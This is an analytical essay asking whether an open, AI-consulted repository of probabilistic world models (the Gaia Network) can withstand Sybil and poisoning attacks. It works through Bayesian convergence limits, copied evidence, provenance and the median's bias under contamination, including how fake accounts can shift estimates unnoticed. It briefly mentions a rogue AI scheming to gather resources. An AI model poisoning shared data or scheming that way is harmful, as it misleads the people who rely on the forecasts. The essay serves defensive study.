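# Can open shared world models withstand Sybil and poisoning attacks?

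## The proposal and the argument that it converges on the truth

An open shared world model is a public repository of models and data about parts of the world. Anyone can add to it under a new name at little or no cost, and people and AI systems use it to make predictions. Most entries are probabilistic models, which are programs that take measurements and return the probability of an outcome, such as a crop failing or a river flooding. The closest familiar example is Wikipedia, but a shared world model gives its users numbers to act on instead of prose.

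*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) describes a Web where publishers post degrees of belief instead of bare facts, and software agents merge these beliefs. In its main example, a security camera's agent must determine whether a stranger with a box at a garden gate is a courier or a burglar. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine the burglary rate from the police, the usual delivery hours from the carrier and the day's orders from the household's records. *Toward a Causal Data Management Ecosystem for Decision Making and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related case for one explicit causal graph that people, agents and learning systems would all query.

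The publishers in Soru's example have no obvious reason to lie, but people who gain from a wrong prediction can contribute to an open repository. Advocates of such a repository argue that Bayesian statistics, together with some way of scoring contributors, will move it towards the truth even when some contributors are hostile.

### A repository for one river

A public repository might hold flood models for a single river. Volunteers along the bank maintain gauges, inspect the levee that protects the town, and upload what they find. Hydrologists upload models that turn those readings into flood probabilities. A landowner who can also upload wants to sell his fields behind the levee as building plots, so he profits if the town believes the levee is safe.

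A town engineer wants to know whether the levee is weak. Her *prior* is the probability she holds before the new evidence, say 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. A gauge-keeper then reports water seeping out at the foot of the levee. What the report is worth depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable such a report is if the levee is weak than if it is sound. If keepers report seepage on 60 percent of visits to a weak levee and on 20 percent of visits to a sound one, the ratio is 3. Bayes' rule then says

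$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio},$$

so the odds go to 3 to 4 and the engineer's *posterior*, the probability she holds after the evidence, is 43 percent. A second keeper who goes and looks for herself, and also finds seepage, takes it to 69 percent. A report of a dry levee pulls the other way. On the same figures it has a ratio of one half.

This arithmetic assumes that the reports are honest. Suppose the engineer gives only an even chance that an account belongs to a real keeper, and reckons that a fake one would report seepage 40 percent of the time whatever the state of the levee. The ratio for a seepage report falls to

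$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 1.7,$$

and one report now lifts her from 20 percent to 29 percent, where a trusted one would have lifted her to 43. A report she is certain is fake has a ratio of 1 and moves nothing. Her "even chance" has to come from somewhere, and in most open systems it comes from *reputation*: a score, computed from an identity's past behaviour, that sets how much its next contribution counts.

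The landowner can try *poisoning*, which means adding, removing or repeating data or models to steer what others conclude from the repository. He can also try a *Sybil attack*, in which one party uses many identities to count as many contributors. For example, he can register forty accounts under plausible volunteers' names and file a dry reading from each.

He wants one particular answer, but not every attacker does. A firm that sells private flood forecasts might just want the public repository to be so full of junk that nobody uses it, and errors in any direction would do that. Another party might want lasting influence more than any particular result. It could build up reputation by reporting accurately for three years, perhaps contribute to the models that score everyone else, and use that influence only in the week of a zoning vote. A defence against one of these aims (pushing one answer,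 degrading everything, gaining lasting influence) can be useless against another. For example, a filter that throws out wild readings will stop much of the junk but may pass a bias of a few centimetres on every gauge.

### The Gaia Network

Kaufmann and Leventov (2023) proposed a repository of this kind for the whole world in *Gaia Network*, which they posted that December on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety is much discussed. They summarized the plan as "an evolving repository and economy of causal models and real-world data".

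They compare the Gaia Network to the Web, but it would have models instead of pages and relations between models instead of links. One model may contain another, summarise it or pass it information. Every model carries a machine-readable *context*, which specifies the system it is about, the data streams that feed it and the controls, if any, that its outputs drive. The system may be as small as one square of farmland or as large as all farms. A model and its context form a "Gaia agent", and a common protocol lets agents publish models, discover and update them, and query what would probably happen under a given plan. The protocol requires a model to declare its context and to take a form that suits approximate Bayesian inference, so that other agents can read it as a claim about the world. Neither requirement concerns the contributor's identity.

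Kaufmann and Leventov want rival models of the same thing to stay available side by side, unlike Wikipedia, where editors have to settle on one text for each article. Each user would choose the model that has made the most accurate predictions for them. In the river example, the landowner's levee model and the hydrologists' model would both remain available, and the engineer would choose between them.

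To help the engineer choose, the network would hold *trust models*. Agents are meant to treat the network's contents as a mixture of knowledge and contaminants. A trust model might estimate the probability that a dataset is bogus from its source's identity or past behavior, replacing her hunch of an "even chance". Kaufmann and Leventov add that trust models are themselves "just more models on the Gaia Network", so they enter it through the same open process as everything else.

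Agents would also keep score, in a unit called variational free energy that comes out of physics and theoretical neuroscience. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, set out the mathematics. For an agent that holds an approximate belief $q$ about a hidden state $x$ after seeing observations $o$, it comes to

$$F(q) = D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o).$$

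The divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the agent's belief matches the exact posterior, and $-\ln p(o)$ grows as the observations become less probable under the agent's model, so a lower $F$ is better. Gaia agents would compare contributions by how much each one reduces free energy, and Kaufmann and Leventov hope eventually to base prices on that reduction. Because $o$ is whatever data the agent has accepted, the score measures fit to those data, whether or not they are true.

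The proposal's full title describes it as a pathway to Open Agency Architecture, an AI-safety plan from a year earlier. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, set out that plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He suggested separating three jobs: learning a model of the world, planning against that model, and acting. Humans would understand the world model as well as they understand existing science, and before anyone carried out a plan, a formal check would establish a limit on how badly it could go. A version-control system would track each edit to the model and which human stakeholders had reviewed it. Kaufmann and Leventov thought this too centralised to get built. They put modelling, preferences and action into the same small agents, each attached to the thing it models, and relied on ordinary economic incentives to attract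 contributors. The wiki entry *Open Agency Architecture*, by Lakin, Leventov and niplav, describes Gaia as related to davidad's plan but "not directly descending from it". The main difference for Sybil and poisoning attacks is that Gaia screens contributions statistically instead of having people review them.

Kaufmann and Leventov argue that a rogue AI would have less room to gather resources and scheme if much of the economy ran through the network. One of their reasons is the network's robustness to "model hacking", so part of the safety case depends on whether the statistics hold.

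By 2026 neither plan had developed as first described. Davidad added a note in March 2024 calling his draft largely outdated, and dropped the name. Its successor is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for verifying what AI agents produce, with cybersecurity as the main use. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad attributed the change to frontier models improving faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. He has since become its technical advisor. Ammann, his successor as director, gave a second reason in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), writing that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late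 2027. Its plans still include a versioned store of formal models that preserves their provenance, where a write can depend on an accompanying proof. A proof checker gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof, so an attacker gains nothing by using forty accounts instead of one, but a proof cannot establish that someone read a gauge correctly.

Gaia is less well documented. Walters and colleagues mention the Gaia Protocol in one sentence, note that some of them are affiliated with it, and then run an experiment on simulated traffic that does not involve the network. In July 2025, ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab*, a directory entry for the research group where two of them work, described the aim as a "safe global communication network of world models" and referred to the protocol in the future tense.

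### The argument in six premises

Kaufmann and Leventov want to show that the network will converge on a truthful body of knowledge and resist adversaries. Their argument has two halves that support each other. The network converges on the truth to the extent that users can filter out or ignore contamination. Filtering, in turn, takes little effort to the extent that the network already holds truth, even against "arbitrarily large amounts of contamination". The argument needs six premises.

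1. **Honest updating on accumulating data approaches the truth.** Here Kaufmann and Leventov follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability theory as the logic of science. An agent takes the network's current state as its prior, updates on what it observes and publishes the posterior, from which the next agent starts. Later observations, experiments and actions eventually correct every error that matters in practice. Questions that no observation could settle, such as lost facts of history, they set aside as irrelevant to the network's purpose.

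2. **Bad models only add noise.** A determined group may flood the network with bad models and even conspire to give them high weights. The genuine knowledge is still there underneath.

3. **Trust models can tell good contributors from bad.** Agents learn which sources to discount, and since they share those judgements, low-quality sources find it harder and harder to have any effect.

4. **The record is append-only and Bayesian updates are reversible, so damage can be undone.** Nobody can erase an earlier entry. Agents can go back through the record, raise the weight of what proved sound, lower the rest and compute their beliefs afresh. Kaufmann and Leventov admit one exception in a footnote. An agent that has assigned a probability of exactly zero or one cannot be moved by any later evidence, and a model with too rigid a structure does this without anyone intending it, by leaving the right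 hypothesis out from the start.

5. **Reality tests the models with little delay.** This premise comes from an earlier part of their post, where they compare Gaia with davidad's plan. Because each agent is wired to the system it describes, its predictions keep meeting outcomes, and Kaufmann and Leventov expect that to protect against deception and collusion as well as honest confusion. They call it "epistemic skin in the game".

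6. **More contributors, and more erroneous models, make the network more robust.** Each bad model gives the filters something to learn from. Kaufmann makes a companion point in the comments under the post: as adopters join, estimates from many sources corroborate one another, and the shared figures become both more truthful and easier to verify.

If all six hold, the river case goes roughly like this. The landowner opens his accounts and uploads his dry readings, along with a model that makes the levee look sound. The keepers go on measuring, and his material is stored alongside theirs without replacing it. Then the first high water of spring comes through the foot of the levee, which his model had given almost no chance of happening. Trust models mark down his accounts. The engineer goes back through the record, removes what those accounts contributed and recomputes. When somebody tries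 the same trick two years later, the filters already have his attack as an example.

In that story, the argument depends mostly on two premises, that contributors can be told apart and that real outcomes arrive promptly. An append-only record preserves the honest readings, but the engineer can remove the fake ones only if she knows which they are, so undoing damage depends on the trust models. The trust models learned from the spring flood, so they depend on outcomes that arrive in time. More bad models help only if someone eventually labels them bad. The other premises help a defender much less when those two premises fail.

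Once the loop is under way, filtering makes the network truthful, which in turn makes filtering easy. But the loop can also run in reverse, because a repository that users distrust loses the contributors who would have corrected it. Kaufmann and Leventov say that for the loop to start, the network has to be "even moderately useful and trustworthy", after which people adopt and improve it. They do not say how much contamination a young network could carry and still meet that condition.

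### What stands behind the argument so far

Kaufmann and Leventov openly call their argument heuristic. They chose this approach because, in their view, formal guarantees that rest on oversimplified assumptions tend to produce false certainty. They say that extensive indirect evidence puts them at ease and that they are still working to get direct evidence. They left a second argument for a longer paper; it is meant to show that the world as a whole tends towards this sort of cooperation. They also list concrete mechanisms against collusion among AI agents as an open research task. Their plan rightly makes wider reliance on the network conditional on "empirical evidence of truthfulness and resilience".

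The Gaia proposal offers two comparisons instead of a proof. The first is with open-source software, which it says works for structurally the same reason. Strangers regularly improve open-source programs, but in most projects a maintainer has to accept their changes, and the Gaia proposal has no one in that role. The second is with the immune system, which gets better at recognising threats through exposure to many of them. A filter can learn from past attacks in much the same way, but pathogens also adapt, some by coming to resemble the body's own cells.

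Kaufmann's company, Digital Gaia, built a demonstration prototype called Fangorn in the first half of 2023. The company was founded in 2022, and its first white paper described a network of artificial agents, each tied to a place, that would work for ecological regeneration. In Fangorn, each agent covers one plot of land. It selects a suitable model and data streams, infers the state of the plot, predicts how the land will develop and, where the model allows, recommends what to do. It then shares its state and parameters with the agents for other plots. The team used GPT-4 to help turn expert knowledge, scientific literature and field reports into a working probabilistic program. Its partners included Savimbo, which manages community-led farming and conservation projects in Colombia.

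Kaufmann reported in the comments that a pilot had validated the first steps of the theory: early users benefit at once, and their contributions make the system more useful to later users. Users kept calling to ask for a finished version, which is decent evidence that people want such a tool. In the same comment, Kaufmann said the team "did not fully implement or validate" either the free-energy economy or the trust models, considering them inessential for a small, controlled pilot but relevant "for use at scale in the wild".

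That was a reasonable way to build a demo for its original purpose. But the pilot did not test the argument about hostile contributors, because it lacked a complete version of the component that has to recognise them. Even in the pilot, farming projects had a reason to misreport, because Fangorn's assessments drew on the projects' own reports as well as public satellite data, and the intended readers included the investors, donors and credit buyers who decide which projects get money.

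## When Bayesian updating converges, and why copies are not evidence

Premise 1 is that beliefs updated honestly on accumulating data approach the truth. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this since the 1940s, each under stated conditions. An open repository may not meet those conditions, and a Sybil attack is an easy way to violate them.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Joseph Doob published the earliest general convergence result in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out its conditions. The true state must be drawn at random from the agent's own prior, and the observations must be drawn independently from the distribution that the true state implies. The model must also be *identifiable*, meaning that no two states imply the same distribution for the data. Under these conditions, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around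 the true state as observations accumulate.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because that "probability 1" is measured by the agent's own prior. Miller notes that an agent who puts all her belief on a single state satisfies the theorem but is wrong unless that state is the true one. In a model with a few parameters, a prior spread over all their values leaves only negligible exceptions to convergence, but with infinitely many parameters the exceptions can be large even when the prior looks sensible.

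Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem in 1965 that holds for a fixed truth, whatever the agent thinks of its chances. It relies on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the $D_{KL}$ in Gaia's free-energy score, which measures how badly a distribution $P$ stands in for the true distribution $P_0$:

$$D(P_0\,\|\,P) = \sum_x P_0(x)\,\ln\frac{P_0(x)}{P(x)}.$$

The logarithm compares the probability of each possible observation $x$ under the truth with its probability under $P$, and the sum averages these comparisons using the true probabilities. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) gives Schwartz's two conditions. The prior must put some probability on models within any given divergence of the truth, however small the divergence, and some statistical test must be able to tell the truth from models that are not close to it.

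Both theorems concern one agent, and a shared world model has many. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins dealt with that case in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, from a series of online economics lectures, works through their proof. Two agents with different priors watch the same stream of data. If neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of the whole future stream draw together until they agree. In QuantEcon's simulation a sceptic expects a coin to land heads 11 percent of the time, an optimist expects 89 percent, and the real figure is 65. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between their forecasts falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 tosses. (For a coin with one fixed bias the guarantee strictly comes from a different theorem, Bernstein–von Mises.)

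Here, the two agents' forecasts of future *data* merge. Two engineers could still disagree permanently about the levee, even if they agreed about every report the repository will ever receive.

Suppose twenty gauge-keepers inspect a weak levee and twelve report seepage, matching the 60 percent expected for a weak levee. The landowner's forty accounts all report it dry. The repository now holds twelve seepage reports out of sixty, or 20 percent, which is the rate expected from honest keepers at a sound levee.

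Over several rounds, accounts that never find seepage would stand out. But the landowner can have his accounts report seepage on a fifth of their visits. The engineer would then see two groups of accounts, one behaving as honest keepers would at a weak levee and the other as they would at a sound one. With more reports, she can describe both groups more precisely, but she still can't learn which one visits the real levee. In Doob's terms, her model is not identifiable once it allows for fake keepers.

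She could keep her model identifiable by leaving that possibility out, but then the model excludes the truth, which is the exception Kaufmann and Leventov admit in their footnote. In an open repository this exception is hard to avoid, because every model of the levee is also, at least implicitly, a model of who is reporting on it.

### The nearest wrong answer

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that when the model does not contain the truth, the posterior still ends up confined, under certain conditions, to a particular set of states, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The set may contain more than one state, and the posterior may keep shifting among them without settling.

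According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Berk also noticed that these states are the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to much larger models and worked out how fast the posterior converges. So an agent with a wrong model still becomes more and more confident in the wrong answer closest to the truth.

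This happens because the log odds between two candidate states move, on average, by $n$ times the difference between their divergences over $n$ observations. A small difference therefore grows into near-certainty, even if both candidates are poor.

Suppose that the levee is weak and half of all reports come from fake accounts that always report it dry. Seepage then appears in 30 percent of reports. The engineer's model has room for only two rates, 60 percent if the levee is weak and 20 percent if it is sound. The divergence from the real stream is 0.184 for "weak" and 0.028 for "sound". After a hundred reports, thirty of them of seepage, the evidence comes to

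$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2}\right)^{30}\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{70} \approx \frac{1}{5{,}700{,}000},$$

or 5.7 million to 1 in favour of a sound levee. Another hundred reports of the same mix would square that figure.

The same model still works under a smaller attack. As long as fakes make up less than about 36 percent of the reports, "weak" remains the nearer answer and she converges on it, even though her model is wrong. To that extent, premise 2, that bad contributions only add noise, is right. Some modelling errors do no lasting harm. For example, Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an analyst who fits a curve while wrongly assuming bell-shaped errors can still recover the right curve.

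In the larger attack, her posterior gives no sign of trouble. She would have to check separately whether either hypothesis fits the observations, and see that 30 percent is unusual under both. Using Gaia's free-energy score only to rank models would not reveal this. Over a long stream, the score's term for the improbability of the observations is, on average, lowest for the model that diverges least from them, so the score would also favour the sound-levee model.

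### Ten fake accounts

It takes far fewer than a hundred reports to do damage. Suppose every honest report is right 70 percent of the time, whether the levee is safe or unsafe, and the engineer starts from even odds. Ten keepers report, seven of them "unsafe" and three "safe". The three cancel three of the seven, which leaves a margin of four:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3} \approx 30 \text{ to } 1,$$

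a probability of 0.967 that the levee is unsafe. The landowner then opens ten accounts and files "safe" from each. If she takes them at face value, the margin becomes four minus ten:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{4-10} \approx \frac{1}{161}.$$

She now puts the probability that the levee is unsafe at about 0.006. Four accounts would have been enough to return her to even odds. An attacker has to overcome only the *margin* among honest reporters, which at this accuracy averages 40 percent of their number.

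The multiplication is correct. Her mistake was to give each fake report a likelihood ratio of 3 to 7 instead of 1.

She might allow for this by trusting the ten keepers she knows and assuming each newcomer has an even chance of being fake. If she thinks a fake report is as likely to be "safe" as "unsafe", each newcomer's "safe" now divides her odds by only 1.5. Ten such reports still lower her probability from 97 percent to 34 percent.

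Now let her apply the same even chance to the newcomers as a group: either all ten are real keepers or one person runs all ten and files the same thing from each. The ratio for the whole batch is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3^{10}}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7^{10}} \approx 0.95,$$

and she finishes at 96.6 percent, almost exactly where she began. Ten independent keepers with 70 percent accuracy would all report "safe" less than 3 percent of the time even at a safe levee, so their unanimity points to a single author. The landowner could make the batch look more natural by letting two or three accounts dissent, though each dissenting report also costs him some of the margin.

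Both calculations use the same reports and the same even chance, so the 63-point gap comes entirely from whether she models the newcomers as ten sources or as one. An estimator that tolerates outliers would also limit the damage, and she could repair it later by deleting the fakes, if she found out which they were. But to use the reports as evidence in the meantime, she has to know which ones come from the same source.

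### Copies and corroboration can look identical

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a general account of this problem. Bara is concerned with anything that multiplies apparent support without adding information, whoever produced it. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown state, $R$ the reports already in hand and $Z$ a new report. Bara calls $Z$ an *epistemic Sybil* when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0.$$

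The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, how much $Z$ would reduce the uncertainty about $\Theta$ for somebody who already has $R$. The landowner's invented readings meet this definition, and so does the post of an honest volunteer who passes on her neighbour's reading in her own words. A report can be an epistemic Sybil for one user and informative for another, depending on what each already has.

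Could software recognise such reports by reading them? Bara proves that in general it cannot. Two reports both give the answer "unsafe", each from a source with 70 percent accuracy, and the prior is even. If the second is a copy of the first, the right posterior is 0.700. If the two sources looked independently, it is

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.845.$$

The reports are the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must return the same number for both. That number will be wrong by at least half the gap, about 0.072, in one of the two cases. The proof holds even when the rule is given each source's exact accuracy, which a real repository would have to estimate.

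A Bayesian can account for possible copying by assigning it a probability. If the second report has an even chance of being a copy, the posterior is 0.753. Across many such pairs, that figure would be right on average, provided half of the second reports really are copies. In an open repository, however, an attacker can influence that proportion. If he learns that the software uses one-half, he can raise the actual share of copies to nine-tenths.

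Bara's theorem concerns a single question, but a defender can learn more from a long record of answers. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) looks for copying across many questions. Accurate sources often agree on true answers, so such agreement is weak evidence of copying. Agreement on the same *false* answer is much stronger evidence, because independent sources tend to make different mistakes. In the paper's opening example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases copy from a third that is often wrong, and a simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The errors they share reveal the copying. For two databases that agree on three correct answers and no wrong ones, the method gives a 0.92 probability that they are independent.

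This method works best when there are many possible false answers. In the model that Dong and colleagues use, two independent sources that are each 70 percent accurate would give the same false answer on 0.09 percent of questions if there were a hundred possible false answers. With only one, as with "safe" against "unsafe", the figure rises to 9 percent, so a shared error is much weaker evidence of copying. The method also depends on identifying which answers are false. It estimates accuracy, truth and copying in turn until the estimates settle, and it assumes that sources are more likely to give the true value than any particular false one. If a landowner's accounts reported honestly for two years and gave the same false report about one levee in one week, the method would have very little evidence of copying.

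### One root, many reports

Discarding every report after the first would also be a mistake. If five people read the same smudged gauge, the later readings help correct the first. Bara calls the original observation an *evidence root*. However many reports descend from a root, together they cannot contain more information about the state than the root did.

Dietrich and List (2004) had worked this out for yes-or-no questions in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each juror is right more than half the time, and their votes are independent given the truth, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List object that courtroom jurors all observe the same body of evidence, not the truth itself, and their votes are independent only *given that evidence*. Adding jurors then brings the majority closer to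 the ideal reading of the evidence, and its chance of being correct approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, but goes no higher. For example, a larger jury will not help if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

Suppose a jury's shared evidence would mislead an ideal observer 10 percent of the time in either direction, and guilt is initially as likely as innocence. Even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury supports only a 90 percent probability of guilt, so a court that demands 95 percent could never convict. Dietrich and List make this point with a jury of ten million. Likewise, if a town commissions one inspection of its levee and a thousand residents read the report and upload their verdicts, the town learns at most what the inspector found.

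Bara's version for measured quantities is short enough to derive here. Let the root be $E = \Theta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$. Each of $m$ reports extracts a figure from the root with an error of its own, $R_i = E + \eta_i$, and these extraction errors are independent with variance $v^2$. The average of the reports is

$$\bar R = \Theta + \varepsilon + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \eta_i.$$

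Averaging divides the variance of the extraction errors by $m$. It does nothing to $\varepsilon$, which sits unchanged in every report. The variance of the average around the truth is therefore $s^2 + v^2/m$, and the precision, which is one over the variance, is

$$J_m = \frac{1}{s^2 + v^2/m}.$$

Since the reports are equally good and equally correlated, no other weighting does better. As $m$ grows, the precision rises towards a limit of $1/s^2$.

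Suppose the error in a gauge's height has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and volunteers' reading errors have the same standard deviation. One report then has a typical error of 14.1 centimetres, and the average of thirty-two reports from that gauge has a typical error of 10.2. Treating the reports as independent would give 2.5 centimetres, but all thirty-two are less informative than two independent reports. Bara simulated the case of equal variances and found that, with thirty-two reports, intervals meant to contain the truth 95 percent of the time did so only 38 percent of the time.

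He then tried it on a real system, with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. He gave the model short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so that the answers could not be in its training data. Each memo stated one business segment's revenue outright, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, and the model had to combine them into a total. The memo's total differed from the company's true revenue by a random error, which stood in for the root's error. Across 300 companies, Bara pooled between one and thirty-two of the model's reports on a single memo.

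The method that treated reports as independent produced 95 percent intervals that covered the truth 94.0 percent of the time with one report, but only 26.3 percent of the time with thirty-two reports from the same memo. A second method used the reports' *provenance*, the record of which sources and steps each came from. It accounted for the shared memo using the formula for $J_m$, and its coverage stayed between 85.0 and 94.0 percent throughout.

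A control shows that the number of reports was not the culprit. Bara held it at sixteen and changed how many memos lay behind them:

| Sixteen reports drawn from | Coverage, reports treated as independent | Coverage, provenance used |
|---|---|---|
| one memo | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| sixteen memos | 92.7% | 92.7% |

When every report had its own memo, the assumption of independence was correct and the penalty for making it disappeared.

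The provenance-based method still fell short of 95 percent coverage, mainly because the model often misread a given memo the same way each time. Bara estimated the correlation between its extraction errors at 0.719. If the errors had been independent, averaging thirty-two readings instead of taking one should have cut the error variance by about two-thirds, but it cut it by only 18 percent. A correlation of $\gamma$ lowers the ceiling on precision from $1/s^2$ to $1/(s^2 + \gamma v^2)$. Accounting for this in the method brought coverage to between 94.0 and 95.3 percent. Bara decided to test this correction only after the simpler formula had failed, but he estimated the correlation on a hundred separate companies, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the improvement.

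All of this comes from one small model and one type of artificial memo, so we should not expect the exact percentages to carry over. But shared mistakes also occur elsewhere, including between *different* models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 items and found that the panel was worth about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten judges is worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree, and reports that changing the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

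That matters when honest contributors use language models to write a repository's entries, as the Fangorn team did with GPT-4. Ten hydrologists with verified identities may upload ten flood models that share a misreading of one survey. The repository would then count that survey ten times, even without an attack.

### What provenance can and cannot settle

An easier defence is to merge reports that look alike. Bara tested a common method, which turns each report's written explanation into a vector and groups those whose vectors lie close together. He gave it four reports at a time, drawn from either one memo or four, with explanations in either similar or dissimilar wording. Changing the wording shifted the number of groups it found by 1.425 on average. Going from one memo to four shifted it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold that made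 a difference in his data, the method either merged at least 84.6 percent of the independent pairs with similar wording or split at least 84.6 percent of the copied pairs with dissimilar wording.

The tiny effect of ancestry is not very surprising, because Bara replaced the model's own explanations with template text. The software that wrote this text never saw the estimates or the reasoning behind them, so the wording had almost no way to reflect the source. The experiment therefore cannot show how often ordinary phrasing reveals a shared source. It does show what happens once someone has removed such clues from the wording, and a landowner with a language model can do that to forty reports in a minute.

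Provenance avoids this problem because it does not depend on wording. If the repository records that forty reports descend from one gauge, the engineer can treat them as forty readings of that gauge. But Bara lists several things that even a good record leaves open. Two reports with separate recorded roots may still share an unrecorded cause, as when two gauges stand in the same eddy or two surveys sample the same few households. A reading can also be wrong even when the record of its origin is authentic.

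A system that gives more weight to independent evidence also gives contributors a motive to falsify the record so that their evidence looks independent. The landowner would claim that there were forty gauges instead of claiming that forty volunteers had read the gauge. Bara concedes that evidence roots are open to Sybil attack unless something outside the reports limits who can create them, such as authenticated hardware or an institution that vouches for the source. He leaves open how to design a system in which nobody gains by lying about provenance.

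*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives a rule the engineer can use if she cannot trust the record. It applies to someone who knows how accurate each source is but not how the sources are correlated, and who wants the best guarantee against the worst possible correlation. With two possible states and two possible actions, she should use the single best source and ignore the others. In one example, a treatment helps Covid patients and harms flu patients. Doctors know how often each illness causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the two occur together. Going by the cough alone guarantees a payoff of 8.5, going by the fever alone guarantees 6.5, and no rule that combines the two symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

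With more actions to choose from, a second or third source can be worth using. When there are two states, the number of sources worth using is at most one fewer than the number of actions, however many sources are available. Premise 6, that more contributors make the network more robust, therefore has little support when nobody knows how the contributors are related. This is a worst-case standard, and a town with decent records of its gauges can reasonably be less pessimistic. A town without them, deciding only whether to evacuate, could guarantee itself no better result from the whole repository than from its one best gauge. To choose that gauge, it would need to know how accurate each one is, and anyone opening a new account can claim any accuracy.

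## What robust statistics can guarantee against poisoned contributions

An engineer who cannot tell which gauge is most accurate can still combine all their readings with a rule whose result a few bad readings cannot change much. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1960s, and their results bear directly on premise 2, that bad models only add noise. If that were true, she would only need to wait for more reports, because independent errors cancel out as they accumulate.

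Suppose twenty-five contributors estimate how high the next flood will crest. Twenty are honest and put it near 5 metres. The firm that sells private forecasts holds the other five accounts and files 50 metres from each. The mean is

$$\frac{20 \times 5 + 5 \times 50}{25} = 14 \text{ metres},$$

which is nobody's honest estimate. The median, the middle value when the estimates stand in order, is still about 5. If the firm opens more accounts, the median stays among the honest estimates as long as the fakes are fewer. With nineteen fakes it is the highest honest estimate, with twenty it lies halfway between 5 and 50, and with twenty-one it is 50.

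An estimator's *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that lets an attacker push the estimate arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median but practically zero for the mean, because a single account can shift the mean by any amount if it submits a large enough number.

### What a minority can do to the median

The landowner would be happy to lower the estimate by a few centimetres, but the breakdown point only describes when an estimate can be pushed arbitrarily far. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) recommends Huber's model because it also lets a statistician calculate how biased an estimator becomes before it breaks down.

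Peter Huber introduced the model in 1964. As *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) sets it out, the reports come from a mixture

$$F = (1-e)\,P + e\,H.$$

A share $1-e$ of the contributions follows the honest distribution $P$, often a normal curve. The rest, the contamination fraction $e$, follows a distribution $H$ that the analyst knows nothing about. Much of the theory also assumes that $H$ is symmetric. If equal numbers of fakes fall above and below the truth, premise 2 is roughly right, because the median loses only some precision. But a landowner who wants a low estimate has no reason to file high numbers.

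Suppose an attacker controls five of the twenty-five accounts and files an estimate from each that is lower than any honest one. The median is the thirteenth-lowest report, which is the eighth-lowest of the twenty honest estimates. Filing 4 metres shifts the median as far as filing zero would, so the attacker can choose plausible values.

The general formula follows from the same counting. Half of all reports must lie above the median, and only honest ones do. If honest estimates are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal curve below $z$ standard deviations, then the shift $m$ satisfies $(1-e)\,\Phi(m/\sigma) = \tfrac12$, or

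$$m = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-e)}\right).$$

The last column below takes $\sigma$ to be 30 centimetres.

| Share of fake reports | Worst shift of the median, in standard deviations | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 4 cm |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10 cm |
| 30% | 0.57 | 17 cm |
| 40% | 0.97 | 29 cm |
| 45% | 1.34 | 40 cm |
| 49% | 2.06 | 62 cm |

The formula does not include the number of reports, so if a fifth of them are fake, the 10-centimetre shift remains whether there are ten thousand reports or ten million. With ten thousand honest estimates and no fakes, the median's random error would be less than half a centimetre. The engineer's stated uncertainty may also hide the shift. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* notes that valid inference would require modelling the contamination, but that analysts commonly use the formulas for clean data.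 If she did the same, she would publish a very narrow interval around a number 10 centimetres too low.

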